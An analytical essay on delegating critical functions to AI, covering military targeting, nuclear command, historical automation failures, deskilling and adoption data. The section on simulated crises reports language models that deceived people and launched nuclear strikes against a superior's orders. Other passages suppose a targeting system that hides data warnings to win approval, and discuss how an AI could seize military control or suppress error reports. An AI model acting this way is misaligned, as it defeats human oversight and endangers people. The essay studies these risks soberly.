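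In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each cell handled 1,000 targets in a day, with everyone working around the clock, the larger one could spend about 48 hours of staff time on each target and the smaller one about 29 minutes.

That comparison exaggerates the loss of human thought. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, estimated that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Three percent of 48 hours is about 86 minutes, so time for analysis would have fallen by about two thirds. The strikes on Iran also involved far more than one cell. Still, an army used to cells of 20 would struggle to assemble 2,000 trained people if it stopped trusting the software.

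Agent Network, a newer set of tools, does more to prepare decisions. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's newer name), AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department says the agents do not select or strike targets themselves. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official from outside the programme said that many Pentagon offices were deploying agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

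On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target date of 1 October 2027 and says the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress. An interim team is bringing together frontline troops, engineers and entrepreneurs to adapt equipment quickly.

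| System | What AI does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | Marks possible targets, ranks weapons, suggests courses of action | Whether a label is right, which weapon to use and whether to strike |
| Agent Network | Scans intelligence and prepares options | Which option to take, if any |
| Autonomous Warfare Command (planned) | Depends on the drone or robot | Depends on the weapon and the orders governing it |

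Funding for autonomous warfare is growing much faster than public information about which decisions the machines may make. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) reports a budget request of about $54 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, up from roughly $226 million. Congress may not approve the full amount, and any money spent on remotely piloted drones would not increase delegation to AI.

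Ordinary office use is spreading too. Fudan University cites a Pentagon statement that more than 1.3 million personnel used its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months of its launch. They entered tens of millions of prompts, an average of at most about 75 each. They also deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which deserve more attention than the prompts because agents can take actions.

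### Anthropic's attempt to set a limit

One supplier, Anthropic, tried to limit military delegation. Its model Claude was the first leading language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it powered Maven's language features during the Iran war. Anthropic had set terms restricting the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but during contract negotiations in 2026 it demanded that Anthropic remove them and allow any lawful use of Claude, and Anthropic refused.

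The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. As of June 2026, Anthropic was challenging the designation in court, with mixed results. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had by then agreed to supply AI on classified networks, though it was unclear which of their models, if any, would run in Maven.

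A company's contract terms are a weak limit on delegation, because a government can look for another supplier. The dispute also showed how a military can come to depend on AI without fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had relied on a single AI vendor and couldn't easily start using other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. He said the department would never rely on one model again. More suppliers would make it easier to remove a bad model, though models from different companies still tend to share mistakes.

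### Approval without real checking

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how software can make the decision to fire while a person is only nominally in control. On 23 March, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery's operators had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the software again misidentified an aircraft as a missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the military had trained its operators to trust the software.

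The soldiers who killed the Tornado's crew fired because they believed a missile was coming at them, not because they were lazy or reckless. If they had been right, waiting for more evidence could have got them killed. Approval is a real check only if the person has time, has information that doesn't all come from the machine, and can refuse without expecting punishment or death. The battery's crew had very little of any of these.

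Cursory human approval can still satisfy official policy. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, explains that several Western armed forces require "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, which stresses judgement over strict control of every action. This flexibility makes sense if 20 missiles are approaching a ship, because nobody has time to approve 20 separate shots and a commander may reasonably set the rules in advance. But the same wording could cover an officer who approves hundreds of targets a day after glancing at each.

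At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

An officer who accepts 99% of a system's suggestions may be approving them without checking, or the system may be excellent, so approval rates alone don't show how much has been delegated. Pistillo and colleagues suggest a test for AI companies that would help to distinguish the two: planting flaws to see whether reviewers catch them. Armed forces could run this test during exercises, for example by labelling a hospital as a barracks, and then repeat it at double the speed. If officers caught nine out of ten errors at the original speed but only three out of ten at double speed, the faster process would delegate more to the system even though its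 formal rules were identical.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation, so accounts of AI's role rest mostly on unnamed sources.

The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the school strike. According to the finding, officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had set the target's coordinates using outdated intelligence. The school building had once belonged to an adjacent military base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, also described a probable intelligence error on the target list. In *Humans — not AI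 — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the strike.

Later reports complicate that verdict but don't overturn it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times account in which an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen among unconnected systems. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the targeting platform itself included warnings to reverify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency".

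The most direct evidence about AI comes from a Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it as a target. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had dissolved its civilian protection mission in favour of "lethality".

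These reports suggest that people supplied the false record, software passed it on as a recommendation, and people approved the strike. Nobody has reported that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. It is unclear whether the same mistake would have happened without AI. Armed forces bombed the wrong buildings because of outdated maps long before Maven existed, as when the United States hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But a slower process with more specialists would have given people more chances to catch the error.

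Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software that compares every target with recent satellite images might detect a playground, but a checker that relies on the same out-of-date records could fail in the same way. The record from before the war gives no reason to assume that AI makes targeting safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

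### Error, misuse and misalignment

The strike on the school in Minab appears to have been an error. The software apparently worked as its makers intended but used a false record. Misalignment could lead to the same strike if a company trained a targeting system to increase the number of recommendations that officers accept. The system might learn that officers accept a target sooner when warnings about old data appear lower on the screen, and move the warnings down without anyone requesting or noticing the change. The school would still be on the target list, and the two strikes would look identical to an outside observer.

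The people giving the orders can also choose a bad objective for the system to optimise. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who says the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems don't assess whether more strikes lead to victory. After nearly nine months and many thousands of strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This resembles proxy drift because the number of strikes rose while the war's purpose went unmet, but here the leaders chose the measure themselves.

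In deliberate misuse, the system does what its commander wants. A president might order automated weapons to fire on a crowd that human soldiers would refuse to shoot. Such misuse may be a more likely way than misalignment for an automated army to end a democracy, and better alignment with the commander would make it easier.

Safeguards against misuse can conflict with safeguards against misalignment. A weapon that refuses unlawful orders protects people from a tyrant, but a general has to trust its judgement about which orders are unlawful. Making it obey every order avoids that problem but leaves the commander unchecked. Keeping human soldiers in the chain of command reduces both dangers, because they can disobey a tyrant and shut down a faulty machine.

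### Nuclear command

Nuclear command is the extreme case in which controlling a few functions is enough to cause a catastrophe. Whoever can order a launch could kill tens of millions of people in an afternoon without running any other part of society, so governments guard launch authority more closely than any other.

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a Soviet bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

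Neither Petrov nor the satellites had authority to launch anything, so the system was only giving advice. But an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves a leader perhaps ten minutes to decide, and advice can largely determine a decision made that quickly. Petrov was also able to compare separate satellite and radar data, and the disagreement between them made him suspicious. Software that merged the two into a single confidence score might have hidden that disagreement, although well-designed software could have made it more obvious.

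The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to retaliate passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to missiles across the country. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

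Perimeter was frightening, but it also had a stabilising purpose, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. Automation can therefore give people more time to exercise judgement, which is an argument for some automation. That argument depends on the system not mistaking an earthquake and a broken cable for a war, and on the officers in the bunker being willing to doubt the system.

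Governments now say that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over that decision. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. A December 2024 law made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out those decisions.

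These commitments cover the decision to launch better than the analysis that informs it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the Pentagon's plan for connecting its forces includes nuclear command, control and communications, and relies on AI to analyse incoming information and speed up decisions. Even if a president personally gave every launch order, those orders could be based on an AI's account of events.

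Promises about AI are also hard to verify. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. An inspector could perhaps confirm that a launch console has a button for a person to press, but could not determine how much that person relies on the screen beside it.

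### Language models in simulated crises

Several research teams have tested what language models would do with this kind of authority. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put eight fictional countries, each run by a copy of the same model, through 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz recount that all five models tested escalated significantly early on, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

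Those models are now obsolete, and the most aggressive was a base version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 14,400 simulations that pressured an agent to take a catastrophic action. Some agents took it, and some deceived people about what they had done, all without being told to. Some launched nuclear strikes after a superior had forbidden them, and better reasoning did not eliminate these behaviors.

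In early 2026 Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare.

These figures don't estimate how often AI would start a nuclear war. Researchers wrote the scenarios to make escalation possible, and a model may play more aggressively because it detects that the scenario is a game. Human players sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games too, so an escalation rate means little without a comparison group. Xu's finding that the agent acted after a superior said no is the most troubling, since it shows disobedience regardless of what a sensible strategy would be.

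The simulations are more relevant to tools that draft options for people than to chatbots with launch authority, which no government is known to be planning. If a model tends to recommend escalation, a commander with ten minutes to decide might receive four options, three of which involve an attack, and choose the mildest attack. The simulations rarely include a model advising a hurried officer, although this is much closer to what armed forces are building.

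### From a bad strike to a catastrophe

The Minab strike was an atrocity for the families there, but it was far smaller than the kinds of catastrophe in this debate. Even if one in every thousand of the 13,000 strikes hit the wrong place, the harm from those 13 mistakes would add up without setting off anything larger. For such mistakes to lead to catastrophe, something else would have to multiply their harm.

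In war the multiplier is usually the enemy's response. Suppose each attack that nobody intended provokes *R* further attacks on average, from either side. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, counting the first attack, is

1/(1 − *R*)

With *R* at 0.5 the total is two attacks, and with *R* at 0.9 it is ten. At 1 or above, the total has no limit in the model, and the exchange continues until someone stops it or runs out of weapons. The model leaves out that real retaliation also varies in size, but it shows why delay is valuable. A rival who waits a day may learn that a strike was a mistake and decide not to retaliate. If both sides hand the response to systems that retaliate within seconds, *R* could rise even if neither system makes more mistakes than the officers it replaced.

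A mass-casualty disaster through military automation requires systems on both sides that respond quickly, weapons that can kill on a huge scale, and nobody able to halt the exchange of attacks. Two ordinary systems with poorly chosen rules would be enough, even if neither sought power. Misalignment makes the danger worse if a system hides evidence that would have led people to stop the attacks.

Disempowerment is different because the AI would have to keep control of military force as well as use it. A misaligned targeting system could recommend bad strikes, but it could not load a missile, refuel a destroyer or arrest a minister, so it would need sailors and mechanics to keep working for it. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told Harper's outlet in September 2026 that the department was not yet good at connecting its supply chains to its data systems. To hold an army against that army's own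 government, an AI would need those supply chains and enough autonomous weapons to replace the soldiers. This would require delegation across the whole military, and robotics limits how soon that could happen.

Military automation is the shortest route in that it requires people to hand over the fewest functions, but it seems to require more safeguards to fail. A country could lose its power grid because one company made a bad staffing decision, with no enemy involved. To lose control of its nuclear weapons, a government would have to abandon a rule it has publicly committed to keeping. Early warning is the most likely exception, because a government could automate most of it without technically breaking that rule, and an officer in Petrov's position would then have less information to check a warning against.

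## What the history of automation shows about critical functions

Civilian industries have been handing critical functions to machines for over a century, and their records are mostly public, whereas armed forces keep much of their automation secret. Telephone companies, airlines, stock exchanges and electricity companies have all automated critical functions. The useful questions about each are whether people really handed the function over, how long that took, what fallback they kept, and what they changed after a failure.

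The history of automation mostly supports the sceptics who expect delegation to be slow, but it gives much less support to the idea that delegation will stay reversible.

### Telephone switching

In early telephone exchanges, an operator connected every call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch to do this in 1889. AT&T, which dominated American telephony, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on California's Santa Catalina Island, 89 years after Strowger's invention.

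Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why AT&T took so long to replace telephone operators with machines, even though it had plenty of money and made its own equipment. One reason was that the early machines saved little and worked no better than operators in trials in the 1900s. Another was that operators, besides connecting calls, timed them, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who had the wrong number. Callers also asked for an exchange by name, which nobody could dial until AT&T put letters on the dial. The company also had to print new directories, rewire its exchanges, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new prices.

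The pace of telephone automation then depended on the size of the town. A network of 45,000 subscribers has over a billion possible connections, so manual switching became very hard in cities, while a village switchboard still worked well. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the small exchanges were not all converted until the 1970s.

Eighty-nine years is therefore a poor guide to how long automation with AI will take. Mechanical switches did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917, and most of the system had changed over within the next 25 years. For any function, we should probably count from when a machine can do the work as well as the staff.

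AT&T kept some operators to help callers, but too few to take over from the machines. By 1930 the company was growing so fast that manual service would soon have needed most of the young women in American cities. The people who knew the work also left it. Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that, a decade later, operators displaced by dialling were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

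The telephone network's worst software failure came on 15 January 1990. AT&T's long-distance switches all ran the same program, and a fault in it let a switch recovering from a problem send messages that crashed its neighbours. Roughly half of long-distance calls failed for about nine hours. Engineers corrected the software. They couldn't have gone back to manual switchboards, because the country no longer had enough switchboards or operators.

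### Flying airliners

Airlines have automated much of their flying but kept their pilots. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in 1914, and airliners were landing automatically with passengers aboard by 1965. Equipment replaced the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer, which cut the cockpit crew from five to two. The remaining two now spend more time monitoring instruments than physically flying, as *Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* notes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this outcome from AI.

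But people who are in position to take over from automation can still fail. In June 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after faulty airspeed readings. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the accident report, which listed the absence of any training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the general problem in 1983. Automation leaves people to handle the rare emergencies, which demand the most skill, and takes away the routine work that would have kept them in practice.

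The US Federal Aviation Administration responded by telling airlines that pilots must maintain their manual skills and keep checking whether automated outputs are reasonable, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*. *Flight rules for clinical AI* says the reforms took from the late 1970s to the late 1990s, and notes that the problem persisted in the 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco. The crew let their speed fall too low on approach because they believed the automatic throttle was maintaining it.

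Regulators have also allowed automation that killed people back into service after its makers changed it. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft pushed their noses down because of false readings from a single sensor on each. Both crashed, killing 346 people. American regulators grounded the model for 20 months. Boeing kept the software but made it compare two sensors and limited how hard it could push the nose down.

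Automation helped make flying far safer over the decades in which pilots handed more of the work to it. Weaker manual skills may be an acceptable tradeoff when failures happen to one aircraft at a time, but they would matter much more if a shared fault disconnected thousands of autopilots at once.

### Trading in seconds

The New York Stock Exchange began routing orders by computer in 1976, and by 2010 programs did most of the trading in American shares. Official accounts describe two failures of those programs.

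The first was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the joint report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

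Because the rule set the program's sales at 9% of trading volume, an eightfold rise in volume would make it sell eight times as fast, even if few of the trades came from anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, and volume rose to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. By 2:45 the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, the price had fallen 5.1%, and buyers' orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

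At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Meanwhile, the disruption had spread to individual shares and funds, and over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it.

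The same fund manager had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year, partly by hand, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The regulators found that selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time. Markets were calmer then, so the comparison is imperfect, but a person selling by hand during the crash would probably have noticed that the buyers had gone.

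The second failure nearly destroyed Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how, in late July 2012, a technician copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a change in 2005 had disabled the part of that function that counted completed trades. The new code reused the switch that had once turned the old function on.

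When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending trades for them without registering that it had filled them. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 19,000 for each order, and lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had chances to stop the faulty trading. The firm's systems had sent them 97 e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the messages weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers malfunction too. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight's employees had the authority to overrule the software throughout, but they didn't understand the fault well enough to use it.

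After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced trading pauses for individual stocks whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, which Knight later broke. Its compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The stock pauses had gaps too. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the post-2010 rules proved inadequate on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of their holdings.

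Markets have an unusually good fallback because an exchange can halt trading, and few people suffer if they can't sell a share for an hour. These cases are therefore encouraging for finance, but a poor guide to functions that have to keep running.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout left about 50 million people without power in the north-eastern United States, the Midwest and Ontario. Power took two days to return in parts of the United States, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, according to the official *Interim Report* (2003).

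Grid companies had already automated a good deal by then, though human operators still made the main decisions. Besides protective relays, the companies had computers that monitored thousands of measurements and sounded an alarm when one went out of range. At FirstEnergy, the Ohio company where the trouble began, the alarm software failed. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the industry's reliability council, found that operators received no new alarms after 2:14 p.m. and took more than 90 minutes to suspect a software problem. By then they had less than half an hour before the blackout. They hadn't warned their neighbours to watch the area more closely, because they didn't know their own monitoring had failed.

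On the scale of delegation depth, the alarm software was only advisory and could not operate any circuit breakers. But operators had stopped looking for trouble themselves and relied on the software to report it, so when it raised no alarms, they assumed nothing was wrong. Like the crew of the Patriot battery earlier that year, they had delegated more than the official roles suggested.

The investigators called for mandatory, enforceable reliability standards and for better training and certification of operators (ACHR News, *Task force issues final report on 2003 blackout*, 2004). Companies kept their alarm software, and a 2005 law allowed such standards. They became binding in 2007, almost four years after the blackout.

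### Evidence that people lose skills

In all these cases the fallback depends on the skills of the people who carry it out. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by Casner and colleagues of airline pilots who had learned to fly manually but then spent most of their careers with heavy automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were rusty but largely intact. Their thinking had suffered far more, and they lost track of where the aircraft was, forgot which step came next and failed to recognise instrument failures.

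A retired grid engineer would probably remember how to operate a breaker long after losing the ability to judge which one to open. This weakens fallback capacity in a control room, where nearly all the work depends on that kind of judgment.

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of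 the later ones.

The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so it would be surprising if they had lost a fifth of their ability in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made doctors less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, the remedy might be much quicker than retraining.

The drop may also have had another cause. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through this observational study. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before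 it was introduced. That difference could be chance, but it could also mean that the patients or the pace of work had changed.

A later trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

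| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI. After it was removed, their results were no different from those at the start once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, so they had neither learned from the AI nor lost skill by using it. That comparison is shaky because three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

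The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian figures are compatible with a change between a fall of about five percentage points and a rise of about two. A real fall of two to five points would fit both studies, though they measured slightly different things. Neither study tests deep delegation, because all these doctors still held the camera and watched the screen. People who had stopped doing the job altogether would presumably lose more skill, and those who had never learned it would have none.

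### The pattern, and an exception

| Function | Handed over? | Time taken | Fallback | Changes after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone switching | Almost entirely | 59 years from AT&T's first dial telephones | None able to carry the traffic | Corrected software |
| Flying | Largely, with pilots in charge | Over a century, and incomplete | Two pilots with less practice | Manual practice, redesigned software |
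| Share trading | Almost entirely | About 35 years | Stopping the market | Automatic pauses, rules for brokers |
| Grid control | Fast responses and monitoring | Decades, and incomplete | Operators and repair crews | Binding standards, better training |

Critical functions get automated, usually over decades, and failures have led to circuit breakers, rules and training. People did not go back to doing the work by hand after a disaster in any of the four industries.

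People can no longer take over from the machines where automation made the job much bigger. No workforce could now connect the world's telephone calls or match its share trades by hand, even if everyone remembered how. In cockpits and control rooms, the number of big decisions stayed within human limits, so people could remain as a fallback. Regulators also insisted on this. Airlines must by law carry two pilots, and might well use fewer if they could choose. The partial, supervised delegation that sceptics predict does occur, but in flying it has depended partly on regulation.

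The Netherlands is an exception to the pattern. Nearly all Dutch voters were using electronic voting machines by 2006, when campaigners showed on television how easily someone could tamper with them. The government withdrew the machines, and the country went back to paper and pencil. Elections are a critical function, so this was a true reversal, but an easy one. Unlike grid control, counting paper ballots takes little training, happens rarely, and can take all night without harming anyone.

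### Where the analogy breaks down

None of these machines had aims of its own. Knight's server wasn't trying to keep trading, and the company's systems had reported the error 97 times. An influence-seeking system would have a reason to prevent such reports. These cases are therefore evidence about whether people will delegate critical functions and how well they recover from malfunctions, but they are very little evidence about what misaligned systems would do with the authority.

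The usual way of learning from failures may also work less well for AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues observe in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) that traditional safety analysis has worked best on systems that behave predictably, don't learn, and have explicitly programmed objectives. Investigators could find the disabled counter in Knight's code and explain exactly what it did, but nobody can yet read an AI model's goals from its weights.

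AI may also spread faster than past automation did. AT&T had to redesign its whole business around a machine that could only connect calls. An AI agent can use an employer's existing forms, software and telephones, so the employer may have to change much less before handing work over. But operators were hard to replace because they did so many small jobs well, and an agent that did most of those jobs reliably but mishandled emergency calls would not be a replacement. If AI does spread in years instead of decades, a delay like the four years it took to get binding grid standards would be long by comparison.

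The four cases are also a biased sample. They are famous because automation was eventually adopted in each and because the failures were spectacular. Projects that people quietly abandoned, as AT&T might have done after its early trials, rarely get a history, so these cases probably make automation look more inevitable than it is. A society that had collapsed because of its machines would also have left few records of what went wrong, so any history of automation will consist mostly of failures that people survived and may make automation look safer than it is.

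## How far work has been delegated to AI so far

In December 2026 Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI. A business counts as using AI whether one person in marketing drafts emails with a chatbot or AI agents run its warehouse. Most adoption statistics similarly measure whether businesses use AI, but the delegation premise is about how much authority they give it. The few figures that come closer to measuring authority are mostly about writing software.

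### What adoption figures count

Estimates of AI use vary widely depending on who is surveyed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) draws on a survey of a representative sample of firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights firms by their number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares firms' answers with individuals' answers. The polling company Gallup surveys employees. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of people at companies in 97 countries.

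| Who answers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, winter 2025–26 | AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | 32% |
| US individuals, November 2025 | Generative AI for work | 41% |
| US employees, August 2026 | AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| US employees, August 2026 | AI at work every day | 16% |
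| McKinsey's respondents, mid-2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

McKinsey's figure is high partly because 36% of its respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and large firms use AI more. The Census figure is low partly because most firms are small. Neither figure is wrong, but people can cite one or the other to argue that AI use is widespread or rare.

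Use is growing fairly steadily. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) reports that 13% of US employees used AI daily in February 2026, three percentage points fewer than in August. Figures for firms are harder to compare over time because the Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and widened the question in November 2025 to cover any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some of the apparent rise since then comes from the new wording.

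Profits are an even more indirect measure of delegation, because a firm can make money from a chatbot that only gives advice, or hand over a whole department badly and earn nothing from it. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents attribute at least some operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. If AI had taken over the main work of many companies, that share would probably be higher.

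### Measures closer to delegation

McKinsey also asks about agents, which it defines as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a task on their own. Among large organisations, 40% are scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% in 2025, while smaller ones stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks this down by function, with 12% in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. These figures don't measure whether a person approves what the agents do.

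A company can use AI heavily while delegating much less to it. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In October, Decrypt reported Google DeepMind's finding that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two percentages count different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but AI evidently writes most of the code while people direct most of the changes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research, but that people are still involved and the whole process has not accelerated significantly.

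OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement could come from researchers choosing better which tasks to hand over. Agents succeeded alone 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

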